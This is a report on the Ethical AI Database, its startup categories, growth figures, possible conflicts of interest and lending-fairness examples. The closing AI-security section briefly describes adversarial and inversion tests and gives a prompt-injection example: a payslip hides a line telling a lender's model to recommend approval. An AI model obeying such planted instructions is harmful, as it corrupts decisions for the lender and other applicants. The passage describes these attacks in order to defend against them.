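# The Ethical AI Database (EAIDB) and its categories of responsible-AI startups

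## What EAIDB is and which companies it counts

The Ethical AI Database (EAIDB) is a catalogue of startups that sell tools or services meant to make artificial intelligence fairer, safer, more private or more accountable. Abhinav Raghunathan launched it in 2022, when he was a graduate student in data science at the University of Pennsylvania. EAIDB also publishes reports and market maps. A market map is a chart that sorts an industry's companies into groups, usually for investors and business customers.

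Most of the companies work with machine learning, so some of its terms recur in this report. A model is a program that has learned patterns from examples, called its training data, and uses those patterns to make predictions or to produce text and images. Deployment is when an organisation puts the model to real use, such as screening loan applications. Bias, for most of these companies, means that a model's results are systematically skewed against some group of people. It often starts in the training data, since a model trained on a lender's past decisions can reproduce the lender's prejudices.

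### Origin, partners and readers

EAIDB's first market map covered the first quarter of 2022. That June, *The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 01* (Raghunathan, 2022) introduced the project on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit, and divided EAIDB's companies into five categories. By 2023 there were eight categories. Raghunathan justified the project by arguing that investors barely knew the field existed, and that founders, funders and policymakers would act sooner if somebody made it visible.

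His two partners were the Ethical AI Governance Group (EAIGG), a community of AI practitioners, entrepreneurs and technology investors who exchange advice on governing AI, and Benhamou Global Ventures (BGV), a venture-capital firm. EAIGG (2022) named BGV as a founding member when it announced its formal launch in April of that year. EAIGG's founder, Anik Bose, is also a managing partner at BGV, according to his profile on the website of INSEAD, a business school.

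Raghunathan described the database's intended users in a longer market study the same year, which Benhamou Global Ventures hosts on its site. They are investors who want to check the risks of AI companies they might back, and risk and compliance teams in large firms that need to find vendors of tools for measuring and managing their own AI. Raghunathan expected new regulation to make the listed companies more important to both groups. He also argued on principle that AI should work for everyone, not just one part of the population.

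EAIDB's reports seem to have had a modest readership. *The Rise of Ethical AI*, Isabella Wang's profile for Impact Entrepreneur, written once EAIDB had its eight categories, puts the total at over 3,000 reads. Wang also mentions contact with foreign government institutions but doesn't name any. Accounts differ on how often the reports come out. Wang says they appear twice a year, while Raghunathan promised quarterly reports in 2022 and again in his chapter of *Beyond the Black Box* (2023), EAIGG's annual report.

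### The two-part definition

EAIDB's definition of an "ethical AI company" has two halves. Such a company either helps customers correct ethical faults in their own AI, or it sells something meant to "remediate elements of bias, unfairness, or 'unethicalness' in society". Raghunathan gives this definition in the market study on the Benhamou Global Ventures site.

The first half covers startups that find or fix faults in an AI system that a customer already has or is building. FairPlay AI, for example, looks for unfairness in the algorithms lenders use to decide who gets credit.

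The second half does not require the customer to have any AI. The startup's product can remedy unfairness in areas that predate AI, such as wages or insurance. Read literally, the wording does not require the product to contain AI either, though the database's name implies that it does.

The P2P Foundation's wiki page *EAIDB* reproduces a self-description in which EAIDB explains its selection differently. There, it sets out to separate companies that solve problems *with* AI from companies that solve the problems *of* AI. A startup that reads X-rays with a neural network is in the first group, and a startup that checks whether such a network performs worse on some patients is in the second. The distinction is useful because almost any AI company can claim to solve some problem, and a list based on that claim alone would include nearly all of them. The distinction fits the first half of the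 definition well.

It fits the second half badly. Pave, for example, sells pay benchmarking, which lets an employer compare what it pays with what others pay for similar work. Raghunathan's market study describes Pave as a startup with tools to solve wage inequality, and *The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 04* (Raghunathan, 2022) lists it under "fair wage benchmarking". Employers paid people unequally long before they had machine learning. If Pave reduces that inequality, it remedies unfairness in society and so meets the definition, but it doesn't solve a problem of AI. At most, it uses AI to solve a different problem, and EAIDB says it sets such companies apart.

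More charitably, EAIDB might count a company such as Pave because its product is a responsible alternative to the biased algorithm a careless competitor would use. That would be a reasonable test, but it is a third one, and applying it would require examining how Pave's product works and what it replaces. Raghunathan's articles each describe Pave in only a phrase and cover neither point.

The issue extends beyond Pave, which belongs to the category of products aimed at a particular industry. Raghunathan says this category tends to be the largest in the database, and in 2022 most of its companies sold to employers. Some of them, unlike Pave, may well work on faults in hiring algorithms. But EAIDB's total also includes some companies that fix problems other than faults in AI, so it does not measure only the market for repairing AI.

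Raghunathan's 2023 chapter in the EAIGG report repeats the two-part definition and adds another, which covers startups that try to solve problems AI and data have created, or that build methods to "unite AI and society" safely and responsibly. The first part of the added definition is close to "the problems of AI". The second part is looser than anything in the 2022 text, and it would be hard to exclude a company on that basis.

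### Entry rules and verification

In practice, EAIDB uses narrower rules, according to Impact Entrepreneur. It concentrates on early-stage companies founded after 2015, on the theory that direct innovation in AI tends to happen there, and it excludes companies that have gone beyond Series C funding. Startups usually raise money by selling new shares in a sequence of rounds, first a seed round and then Series A, B and C. A company that reaches Series C has typically found its customers and wants money to expand. The limit therefore excludes the most heavily funded startups as well as the big established vendors.

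The third rule is that a company's core business must be "responsible-enabling", EAIDB's term for helping others use AI responsibly. The rule is meant to keep out firms that merely profit from the word "responsible". FairPlay passes easily, but Pave is again doubtful, since an employer that buys pay data is not obviously using AI more responsibly as a result. EAIDB concedes that it gets pushback over what "responsible-enabling" means. Wang's profile does not record who objected or why, but the Pave case suggests one possible reason.

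EAIDB can verify a company either indirectly or directly. For indirect verification, the team checks from the outside whether the company has researchers working on explainability (making a model's decisions understandable to people) or fairness, whether its products fit one of the eight categories, and how much it posts about responsible AI on social media. For direct verification, the team meets the founders, discusses technical details and sometimes watches a demonstration.

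The social-media criterion is odd for a database meant to screen out buzzwords, because a firm that trades on the word "responsible" will post about it often. A research team is better evidence because it is hard to fake. Meeting the founders is better still for learning what a product is supposed to do, though they also have the most to gain from a favourable entry. Neither route, as Wang describes it, includes an independent test of whether the product reduces bias or protects privacy.

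At the time of the profile, EAIDB was tracking over 260 companies and had directly verified around 45% of its database. If that percentage applies to those 260 companies, the team had met the founders of roughly 117 and knew the rest only from outside. Wang attributes the shortfall to the team's small size and says it plans to verify a larger share.

A rival map shows how much such totals depend on the rules for counting companies. The venture firm MMC covered about 125 responsible-AI companies in 2024, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Who's Who in Responsible AI*, which is under half of EAIDB's earlier figure. MMC sorted them into governance, quality, and security and privacy, and a company like Pave doesn't clearly fit any of these groups. MMC may also have searched less widely, so the gap can't be attributed to definitions alone. About three-quarters of its companies had raised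 no money beyond the earliest rounds, which suggests that EAIDB's Series C ceiling excludes few companies, though large ones.

### The growth figure

The best-known number from EAIDB's first year is a growth rate. Raghunathan reported that 28 of its companies were active in 2016 and 153 in 2022. The increase is 153 − 28 = 125 companies, and 125 ÷ 28 = 4.46, or 446%. The yearly rate is the constant rate *g* that would take 28 to 153 in six steps:

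28 × (1 + *g*)⁶ = 153, so 1 + *g* = (153 ÷ 28)^(1/6) ≈ 1.327

That is 32.7% a year, as Raghunathan says. The difficulty is with the 2016 figure of 28, because EAIDB did not exist that year. Raghunathan arrived at it later by working out which companies in his 2022 database were already running in 2016.

A retrospective count like this misses any company that was active in 2016 but closed before EAIDB began looking, which can greatly overstate growth. For example, if an industry had 153 companies in every year from 2016 to 2022, with about a quarter closing each year and new ones replacing them, a researcher who listed only the survivors in 2022 would find 28 that dated back to 2016. The researcher would then calculate growth of 32.7% a year for an industry that had not grown. The real field very probably did grow, and the database may also have held some closed firms, since Raghunathan's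 word "active" doesn't rule this out, but the published figure does not separate growth from turnover.

The founding-date rule would also distort the growth figure. If EAIDB admitted only companies that started after 2015, the 28 were the companies that started in 2016, and the base left out every older firm. If there were 40 older firms, all still running in 2022, adding them to both years would give 68 and 193, a rise of 184%, or 19% a year. Under a strict rule, the counts would also mean that the number of new companies fell from 28 in 2016 to an average of about 21 a year over the next six years, when 125 started.

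It is unclear whether the rule applied in 2022. Impact Entrepreneur documents it only later, and as a "primary focus" rather than a strict requirement. The market study on the Benhamou Global Ventures site describes a ten-year trend of consulting firms outgrowing software companies, which would be hard to observe in a database with no companies founded before 2016. However, the growth figure starts in 2016, the first year the rule would allow.

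The number of startups does not show that the field is profitable, because startups can operate for years on investors' money. Raghunathan also concluded from the count that the field is clearly profitable, but later in 2022 he wrote that demand for responsible tools to run and monitor models was somewhat limited in Europe and the United States.

### Possible conflicts of interest

Impact Entrepreneur credits EAIDB with helping listed companies reach venture funding and clients, so it matters who has a stake in those companies.

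In February 2021, BGV led an $11 million Series A round in Zelros, a company that sells AI software to insurers (Zelros, 2021). In an October 2022 article, Raghunathan named Zelros as one of three examples of a successful type of company, the specialist that serves a single industry in depth. The article mentions neither BGV's investment nor the partnership with BGV, though his market study discloses the partnership and states that the views are his alone.

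Fiddler, which sells software for monitoring models, is a weaker case. Raghunathan named it among the leading companies in the same article, but Mozilla Ventures' *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Power the Control Plane* (2026) lists BGV as a new investor only in January 2026. However, founders from Fiddler, Zelros and the data company Snorkel had already spoken at the launch event that EAIGG held with BGV in April 2022, and Raghunathan used all three companies as examples in articles that year. The more likely risk here is that a small team finds its examples among people it already knows.

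Raghunathan also has a tie to FairPlay AI, which his biography in the 2023 EAIGG report lists among his past employers. In the October 2022 article, he recommends FairPlay to lenders whose needs go beyond a general-purpose tool. He also says it makes lending fairer while raising the lender's profits, but he gives no figures for either effect. The biography gives no dates, so he may have worked there before or after the article. No source shows that any of these connections got a company into the database or kept a competitor out.

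### Activity since 2024

The latest EAIDB report that searches found covers the first half of 2024. Raghunathan discusses it in *Ethical AI database with Abhinav Raghunathan*, an undated podcast episode from Enzai, which sells AI-governance software. Searches found no dated sign of activity in 2025 or 2026, but the project may still be running, since a small team can maintain a database without publishing reports. In an undated Educative profile, *Abhinav Raghunathan*, he writes in the present tense that he runs EAIDB, but the page could be several years old.

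## The categories for data, model monitoring and governance

Three of EAIDB's categories correspond to stages in the life of an AI system. Companies in the Data for AI category work on the data before anyone trains a model. Monitoring companies track the model while it is in use, and governance companies help the organisation that is accountable for the system.

To compare them, suppose a lender received 100 applications from each of two groups and approved 60 from group A and 42 from group B. The approval ratio is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70. The lender then trained a model on those decisions, which now approves 60% of new applicants from group A and 42% from group B.

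### Data for AI

*The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 02* (Raghunathan, 2022) sorts data companies into three groups. Data sourcing and observability companies collect data, label it or look for bias in it. For example, Humans in the Loop in Bulgaria uses people to gather and check varied datasets. Synthetic data companies generate artificial records that statistically resemble a real dataset. Data privacy companies control who may see or transfer data, and Eder Labs in Bangalore does this down to individual table cells.

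The market study on the Benhamou Global Ventures site also lists data sharing, which covers permissions and safe transfer. Raghunathan's article puts that work under privacy, so the two lists probably cover much the same companies. EAIDB leaves out ordinary cybersecurity, which has its own market maps. The market study, however, names cybersecurity firms among the main competitors of the data-sharing and privacy startups.

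Banks and telecoms companies were quick to buy synthetic data, according to Shalini Kurapati, who runs the synthetic data company Clearbox AI, while healthcare hesitated. Synthetic data companies made up most of the category in 2022. For a table of loan applicants, their method has four steps:

1. The company takes a seed dataset, here the lender's real table, with a row for each applicant and columns for income, debt and the lender's decision.
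2. It fits a generative model to the table. The model learns how the values in each column are distributed and how the columns relate, for instance how much less often the lender approved people with heavy debts.
3. It draws new rows from the fitted model, as many as the customer wants. These rows describe people who do not exist.
4. It compares the new table with the real one. The two should be similar enough for the new table to be useful, and many vendors also test that they are not so similar as to give real people away.

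A faithful synthetic copy of the lender's table would reproduce the gap between the groups, so the company has to correct it on purpose. Fairgen, an Israeli startup, sells a correction for demographic parity, the condition that every group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate. One simple way to reach parity is to add *x* synthetic approved applicants to group B until its rate matches group A's:

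(42 + *x*) ÷ (100 + *x*) = 0.60, so *x* = 45

Group B then has 87 approvals out of 145, and the lender retrains its model on the larger table. The new model may still favour group A if real applicants from the two groups differ in income or debt. Its training data also includes 45 approvals that no loan officer made. Raghunathan points out that demographic parity is only one of countless measures of fairness, which often conflict.

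#### Does synthetic data remove privacy concerns?

A generative model can fit its seed data so closely that it memorises individual records, and traces of them then appear in the synthetic rows it produces. This finding from research on leakage contradicts the market study's claim that synthetic data raises "no privacy concerns" because it no longer refers to real people.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined what twelve synthetic data vendors tell their customers. Almost all claimed to comply with privacy laws, but many backed the claim with similarity tests. A typical test measures how close the synthetic records are to the real records used for training, then does the same for a set of real records held out of training. The synthetic data passes if it is no closer than the held-out data.

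These tests return exact scores, so an attacker who can run them repeatedly on slightly altered tables can learn from how the scores change. Using such an attack on five datasets, Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers, the records least like the others, from synthetic data that had passed the tests. (Ganev works for SAS, which owns one of the twelve vendors.)

That attacker needs access to the fitted model and the test scores, which someone who only downloads a finished dataset doesn't have. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this weaker attacker, who has the synthetic data and at most a comparable sample of real people, and tries to work out whether a particular person was in the seed data. An insurer, for example, could check whether an applicant appears in the data behind a hospital's synthetic cancer dataset, and so learn the diagnosis.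 Across 48 datasets and nine types of generator, higher-quality synthetic data revealed more about who was in the seed data. This is awkward for the vendors, because the market study describes them as competing on how closely their data resembles the original.

The established protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise while the generator learns. Take any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs. A differentially private algorithm *A* satisfies

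P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ close to zero, one person's presence can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise, which makes the data less accurate. Labelling a generator differentially private does not guarantee this protection. Ward and colleagues found that PATE-GAN, a generator designed to be differentially private, could still fail under attack. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed that running similarity tests on the exact data alongside a private generator leaks information the generator was meant to protect.

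Customers may also struggle to find out which protection they are buying. Ganev and De Cristofaro recorded the vendor Tonic as supporting differential privacy and DataCebo as not supporting it. But in *Position*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) report that Tonic only mentions differential privacy, while DataCebo offers a measurable guarantee. The products may have changed between the two assessments.

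Zhao and colleagues also argue that the remaining risk is greatest for rare and minority records, because a generator has few similar records to blend them with. In a lending table with few minority applicants, the people a bias correction is meant to help could therefore be the most exposed. Synthetic data can still be safer to share than the real table, but *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) concludes that it should not count as anonymous without added protection.

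#### Acquisitions of synthetic data companies

The market study predicted that synthetic data companies might crowd each other out, since starting one was fairly easy. Larger companies have since bought several of them. The analytics software company SAS acquired Hazy in November 2024. Nvidia reportedly paid more than $320 million for Gretel in March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly acquires Gretel for $320M+ to strengthen AI training tools* (2025). The market study had used Gretel as its example of a supplier of privacy and synthetic data.

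### ModelOps, monitoring and explainability

ModelOps, or MLOps, means the tools and routines for deploying, running and maintaining machine-learning models. EAIDB first called its category "ModelOps, Monitoring, and Observability", but had changed "Observability" to "Explainability" by the 2023 EAIGG report. The companies in the category sell much the same three functions under either name.

The first is drift detection. Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or outputs that can make the model less reliable. During a recession, for example, the lender may get applicants with lower incomes than any in the model's training data. The software compares recent data with an earlier baseline and raises an alert when they diverge.

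Bias detection compares results between groups. A monitoring company would compute the lender's approval ratio every month and alert the lender whenever the ratio fell below a chosen level. If that level were 0.80, the model would trigger the alert from its first month. The monitoring company would not normally repair the model itself.

The third function is explaining individual decisions, often with Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its inputs. Suppose an average applicant scores 50 and one rejected applicant scores 30. This applicant's debt alone would bring the score down to 44, the postcode alone to 42, and both together to 30. Debt lowers the score by 6 points if it is counted first and by 12 if it is counted after the postcode, an average of 9. The postcode lowers it by 8 or 14, an average of 11. Together they account for the missing 20 points. A large share for the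 postcode would be worth investigating, since where people live can stand in for the group they belong to. According to the market study, experts dispute whether Shapley values properly explain deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks.

#### Why generic monitoring is excluded

The market study excludes companies that offer only generic monitoring but gives no reason. One reason may be that generic tools can miss disparities like the one in the lender's case. These tools track whether a model is running, how fast it responds and whether its data or accuracy has drifted. The lender's model could pass all of these checks for years while approving 42% of one group and 60% of the other, because a constant gap is not drift. Without the exclusion, EAIDB would also have to list much of the MLOps industry.

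In practice, it is hard to separate responsible-AI startups from general MLOps vendors. According to the market study, many of the listed companies present themselves as traditional MLOps firms that offer bias software as an extra. Large vendors such as Amazon and DataRobot have also added bias features to their generic products. Raghunathan expects the specialists' tools to be better because monitoring is their main business. This is plausible, but he cites no comparison.

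#### 2021.AI and KOSA AI

Monitoring companies were also moving towards governance. *The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 03* (Raghunathan, 2022) attributes the move to weak demand and a crowded market. Finance and healthcare were the best customers because their regulators already set clear standards. Layla Li, chief executive of the Dutch startup KOSA AI, said there was "next-to-no demand for ML monitoring alone" in other sectors in the European Union. KOSA used compliance to attract customers, who often came back for features such as data observability.

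2021.AI took a similar approach. Rasmus Hauch, its chief technology officer, described turning legal text into controls and rules, then translating those into metrics that data scientists can use. The company's services ran from creating data to retiring a model, so they involved all three categories.

EAIDB kept both KOSA and 2021.AI in the monitoring category because it judged monitoring to be their core function. Raghunathan called such companies "MLOps+". The category is reasonable for KOSA if its product mostly does monitoring. It is harder to defend for 2021.AI, because a process that starts from legal text and ends with monitoring looks more like governance.

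#### Buyers from outside the category

By 2026, larger software companies were putting pressure on the category. *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026) reported in August that Dynatrace, which monitors ordinary business software, had agreed to buy the AI monitoring company Arize for $915 million. Dynatrace had completed the purchase by early October, according to *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026).

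The security company CrowdStrike plans to buy Fiddler, one of EAIDB's own examples, as Deutscher reported in November in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026), Fiddler's software now records the activity of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), and CrowdStrike plans to sell it as Falcon Observe if the purchase closes. Fiddler may well keep its bias features, but a general record of what agents do is close to the generic monitoring that EAIDB set out to exclude.

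### AI audits and governance, risk and compliance

Governance, risk and compliance (GRC) means assigning responsibility, assessing risk and showing that an organisation meets its rules. Raghunathan (2023), in *The Ethical AI Startup Ecosystem 05*, calls GRC companies the "brakes" of the industry. Some are consulting firms, including BNH.ai, a law firm that advises on bias. Others, such as Credo AI, Monitaur and Saidot, sell software platforms. Nearly all sell to managers, lawyers and compliance staff, whereas data and monitoring companies often sell to technical teams.

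According to EAIDB's market study, most companies in the category are consulting firms, but in May 2023 Raghunathan put the split between consultants and platforms at almost 50–50. He said the balance had shifted towards consultants over the previous three years. He also reported that the number of consulting firms grew by about 26% a year from 2019 to 2022, which would double it in three years.

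The category's boundary is loose. In the EAIGG report, Raghunathan calls GRC products a "catch-all" at the end of the machine-learning process and says that companies from many other lines of business were launching their own. EAIDB later made consulting a separate category. *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also separates consulting from independent auditing. This is useful because a consultant who helped the lender design its approval process should not then certify it. IAPP also notes that many vendors work across several of its groups.

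#### Three types of platform

Raghunathan divides most GRC platforms into three types, and each would treat the lender differently.

A "policy box" platform stores the rules of a region or legal framework and assesses a company's risk against them. It would show the lender which rules apply to a credit model and which documents are missing. If the rules only required the lender to examine and record the gap, the lender could pass with its ratio unchanged at 0.70.

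A testing and auditing platform measures a model against a set of criteria that somebody has to choose. US hiring guidelines from 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender used that threshold, its model would fail, and it would have to approve at least 48 of 100 applicants from group B to pass.

Stakeholder inclusion platforms bring people from different backgrounds into the decision. The lender could ask loan officers, lawyers and applicants from group B whether they find its approval criteria acceptable. Their answers don't provide a pass mark, but they can reveal objections that the other two types would miss.

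#### What an auditor might find

A human auditor would also ask what causes the gap. Suppose the lender's records show this pattern:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 45 of 50 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| High debt | 15 of 50 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All applicants | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

At each level of debt, the lender approves both groups at the same rate. The overall gap arises because more applicants from group B have high debts. The auditor has to judge whether debt predicts repayment well enough to justify the gap, and whether the lender could use a criterion that excludes fewer people from group B.

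The finding also affects how we judge the data company's correction. If the 45 synthetic approvals had the same mix of debts as group B's real approvals, about 26 of them would have high debts. In the new training data, the lender would then approve 47% of high-debt applicants from group B and 30% of those from group A. Some people would defend this as a remedy for past disadvantage and others would call it unequal treatment, and we can't tell from the ratio of 0.70 who is right.

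All three companies would calculate the same ratio, but they can see and change different things. The data company has the training table, the monitoring company has the live decisions, and the auditor has the lender's documents and staff. EAIDB's categories therefore sort companies by where they intervene, which makes a company that intervenes in two places harder to categorize. For example, a testing platform that runs every month is hard to tell from a bias monitor.

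### Consultants, platforms and regulation

The market study forecast that firmer rules would favour platforms. Consultancies had grown faster than platforms for ten years, partly because governments could not agree on good practice and clients needed people to interpret the uncertainty. Raghunathan reasoned that once laws set concrete metrics, software could enforce them automatically.

Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, of the consulting firm Kairoi, suggested the reverse order to Raghunathan in 2023. Platforms might win at first, because companies need to respond quickly to changing rules, but consultants could take the larger share later, when companies need help choosing among too many platforms. He also argued that no AI is ever completely responsible, so there is always room for another perspective. He has a commercial interest in this view, but Raghunathan found that many clients already relied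 on consultants to guide their use of platforms, so platforms and consultants could both grow.

Li predicted in 2022 that companies would flock to ethical AI products once the EU's AI Act forced them to. By January 2026, IAPP was reporting a significant increase in both the need for AI governance services and the number of companies offering them, though its summary gives no sales figures and does not attribute the rise to the Act.

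The Act's text, as adopted in 2024, gives each forecast some support. It classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but lets their providers check their own compliance without an outside body, which favours software for tests and documentation. But although the Act requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, it doesn't set an acceptable approval ratio, the kind of concrete metric Raghunathan's forecast depended on. A platform can confirm that the lender examined its data, but somebody still has to decide whether a ratio of 0.70 is good enough.

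In the United States, by contrast, Raghunathan saw slow regulation as the obstacle in 2022. Most organisations there already used AI and knew its problems, but nothing forced them to buy ethical AI tools. In the EAIGG report a year later, he still found little incentive for businesses outside highly regulated fields, though he thought the visible faults of AI text and image generators were starting to change this.

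## Targeted products, open-source tools and the change from five categories to eight

Some startups responded to weak demand by focusing on a single industry. In 2022, EAIDB put them in Targeted AI Solutions and Technologies, along with companies whose technology is useful in many industries. The fifth category, Open-Source Solutions, covered tools whose code anyone may use and change. A year later, EAIDB had eight categories, which no longer included the targeted one.

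### Targeted solutions and technologies

A targeted solution deals with an ethical problem in one industry. According to the market study on the Benhamou Global Ventures site, these products can sometimes be described as "a more ethical way to" do something. FairPlay works on lending, and Diversio measures diversity and inclusion for employers. Just Insure bases its prices on how a customer drives, which reduces the need for background data that can stand in for race. However, driving data can also stand in for race. An insurer that charges more for night driving will charge night-shift workers more, and some racial groups may work more night shifts than others.

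Targeted technologies are more general. The market study and Raghunathan's October 2022 article name six between them:

- Deepfake detection looks for signs that AI made or altered an image, recording or video. Sentinel used it against identity theft.
- Toxic-content detection flags abusive or hateful posts and messages.
- Facial recognition identifies people from their faces. Raghunathan praised AlgoFace for the way it sourced its data and trained its models.
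- Causal AI estimates what would happen if something changed, whereas ordinary machine learning finds patterns that may not reflect cause and effect. causaLens sells it to insurers and investment managers, among others.
- Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with several owners. Integrate AI is EAIDB's example.
- Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules that people can read. UMNAI sells it as a way to build human knowledge into explainable models.

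In federated learning, each participant trains a model on its own data and sends only the resulting settings to a central server, which combines them. Suppose one bank has 3,000 loans, and its model deducts 4 points for heavy debt. Another has 1,000 loans and deducts 8. A simple server would weight the two by their number of loans:

(3,000 × 4 + 1,000 × 8) ÷ 4,000 = 5 points

Neither bank has seen the other's customer data. Raghunathan says the method offers privacy guarantees that traditional machine learning can't match, but an attacker can sometimes work out training data from the settings a bank sends, so guaranteeing privacy requires an added protection such as differential privacy. The method also doesn't remove any bias in the banks' past decisions.

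### Specialists and generalists

Raghunathan distinguishes specialists, which serve one industry in depth, from generalists, which sell the same tool across industries. In his example, a lender that wants a fair model quickly can give its data to a generalist such as Arthur, but may need FairPlay, a specialist, to find the faults in a model it already uses.

A specialist usually has to displace an established supplier, and Raghunathan doesn't think fairness alone will persuade a customer to switch. The product also has to benefit the business. For FairPlay, this means finding good borrowers the lender would otherwise have missed. The lender in the earlier example rejected 58 of 100 applicants from group B. If FairPlay picked out 10 of them who would repay, the lender could approve 52 instead of 42. Its approval ratio would rise from 0.70 to 52 ÷ 60 = 0.87, and it would earn interest on 10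 more loans. If most of the 10 defaulted, the ratio would be the same, but the lender would lose money and the borrowers would have debts they couldn't pay.

About 92% of the companies in the targeted category had raised some funding by October 2022, compared with 77% in ModelOps and 78% in Data for AI. Raghunathan suggests that investors find specialists easier to understand because they sell to only a few types of customer. He cautions that funding rates are weak evidence of a startup's success and offer only "minimal validation" of its approach.

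The comparison is weak support even for Raghunathan's theory. The 92% covers the whole category, which includes companies such as causaLens and AlgoFace that are generalists by his own definition. Age could also explain the gap. Most of the targeted companies in the market study sold hiring products, which boomed in the mid-2010s, so they may have had longer to find investors. If 30% of unfunded startups raised money each year, whatever they sold, 76% would have raised some after four years (1 − 0.7⁴) and 92% after seven (1 − 0.7⁷). At that rate, three extra years would be enough to produce the difference he found. He doesn't give the companies' ages, so we can't tell how much of the gap age explains.

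These percentages don't measure whether the products work. Investors back startups they expect to profit from, often before those startups have many customers, and one small seed round is enough for a company to count as funded. To test whether FairPlay's software works, somebody would have to compare approvals and repayments at lenders that use it with those at similar lenders that don't. Such comparisons are hard to make across the industry. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the standardised data needed to track progress in fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist.

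Raghunathan expected more companies to specialize, though he thought the leading generalists (Fiddler, Arthur and Credo AI) would stay at the top. But within a year, he wrote in his chapter of the 2023 EAIGG report that companies selling across industries were replacing those that built models for HR departments.

### Open-source tools

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, inspect and modify the code. Most of the tools in EAIDB's open-source category dealt with privacy, bias detection or explainability, and most of the organisations behind them were not for-profit. Exceptions included Lens, a tool from Credo AI, which also sells a governance platform. Even the original five categories therefore separated two products of one company.

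Data scientists could already use free tools to generate a synthetic dataset, train a model under a fairness constraint, explain its decisions and check it for proxy bias. According to the market study, paid products therefore had to be easier to use, handle larger workloads or come with better support. Raghunathan also thought open-source projects could keep up with fairness research better than companies could, because they cost almost nothing to start. His example, Deepchecks, was averaging three code changes a day.

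By 2023, he had found that most open-source tools for responsible AI were for MLOps or explainability, while the few libraries for fairness and bias mitigation were poorly maintained and understaffed. Starting a project is cheap, as he had said, but somebody has to maintain it for years. Poor maintenance matters little for a simple measure such as an approval ratio, which a lender can calculate without a library, but software that corrects a model during training can stop working when the tools around it change.

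The way these startups make money may explain the gap. Several startups in the database used a "freemium" model, in which the basic software is free and customers pay to run it at scale. Hugging Face, for example, built a community around free language models and then offered them at scale through partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. A company like this has more reason to maintain code that customers run every day than a fairness test that they run once a year.

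New open-source work in 2023 mostly concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Nearly every major MLOps company in EAIDB released tools for them, and projects such as Guardrails AI and Rebuff were meant to control the models' behaviour or protect them from attack. Attention may have stayed on these models. When the AI Alliance, an industry group, later surveyed its members about open-source trust tools, they named gaps that included autonomous agents and the trustworthiness of data and supply chains. They did not name fairness libraries, although they may have counted fairness under a broader heading such as evaluation for particular uses.

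### The eight categories

EAIDB probably changed its categories in the summer of 2023. On 21 May, Raghunathan still called GRC the last category and counted consulting firms in it. On 1 August, the startup Adversa AI (2023) announced that EAIDB had listed it under AI Security, a category it described as a recent addition. Impact Entrepreneur names all eight, which correspond to the original five roughly as follows:

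| Category in 2022 | Later category | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Data for AI | Data for AI | None in the name |
| ModelOps, Monitoring, and Observability | MLOps and ModelOps | New name |
| AI Audits and GRC | AI GRC; Consulting | Split (inferred) |
| Targeted AI Solutions and Technologies | Model and Platform Builders; Alternative ML | Split (inferred) |
| Open-Source Solutions | Open Source | Shorter name |
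| None | AI Security | New category |

EAIDB's published articles don't explain either split, but there is good evidence for both. In his 2023 chapter, Raghunathan discusses causal, federated and neurosymbolic AI under Alternative ML. He had placed the same three techniques in the targeted category a year earlier. He discusses products for HR, finance and healthcare under Model and Platform Builders. That category may be broader than its predecessor, since he also associates it with tools for building models with little programming. Consulting very probably came out of GRC, because EAIDB had defined GRC as consulting firms and platforms. The 2023 chapter has no separate heading for Consulting.

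Raghunathan said the new categories were meant to capture the trends of 2023 more accurately, especially the boom in generative AI. Language models had made old problems more visible, including toxic output and the use of copyrighted data. He also noted that security was attracting more investor attention than any other category.

Hiring products, meanwhile, were in decline, and EAIDB had found no new startups in that area since 2020. In 2022, Raghunathan had blamed a shortage of distinct problems to work on: hiring offered interviews, pay and diversity measurement, while finance had several kinds of lending as well as marketing. In 2023, he suggested instead that HR departments were building their own models, though both explanations could be true. His account of finance is harder to follow, because he says that it was scaling rapidly and then that responsible AI had gained little momentum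 there.

These reasons explain the AI Security category well, but not the Consulting category. The decline of hiring products helps explain why EAIDB no longer needed a category built around them.

EAIDB may have changed the list again since then. After its report on the first half of 2024, it published a newsletter in March 2025 and, according to Larkin's *Awesome AI Market Maps*, a market map for 2025 in January 2026.

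### Security for AI

EAIDB defines AI Security as "security for AI", as opposed to "AI for security". The category covers companies that protect AI systems from attack, but not those that use AI to spot intruders on ordinary computer networks. The distinction was useful in 2023 because most discussion of AI among security specialists was still about how attackers and defenders could use it, as Venture in Security's *Securing AI* (2023) observed.

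Raghunathan lists several tests that these companies sell. In an adversarial test, the tester makes small changes to an input to see whether the model gives a wrong answer, for instance adjusting a loan application until the model approves it. An inversion test tries to reconstruct training data from the model's outputs. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model will read. An applicant might add a line to a payslip telling the lender's model to recommend approval.

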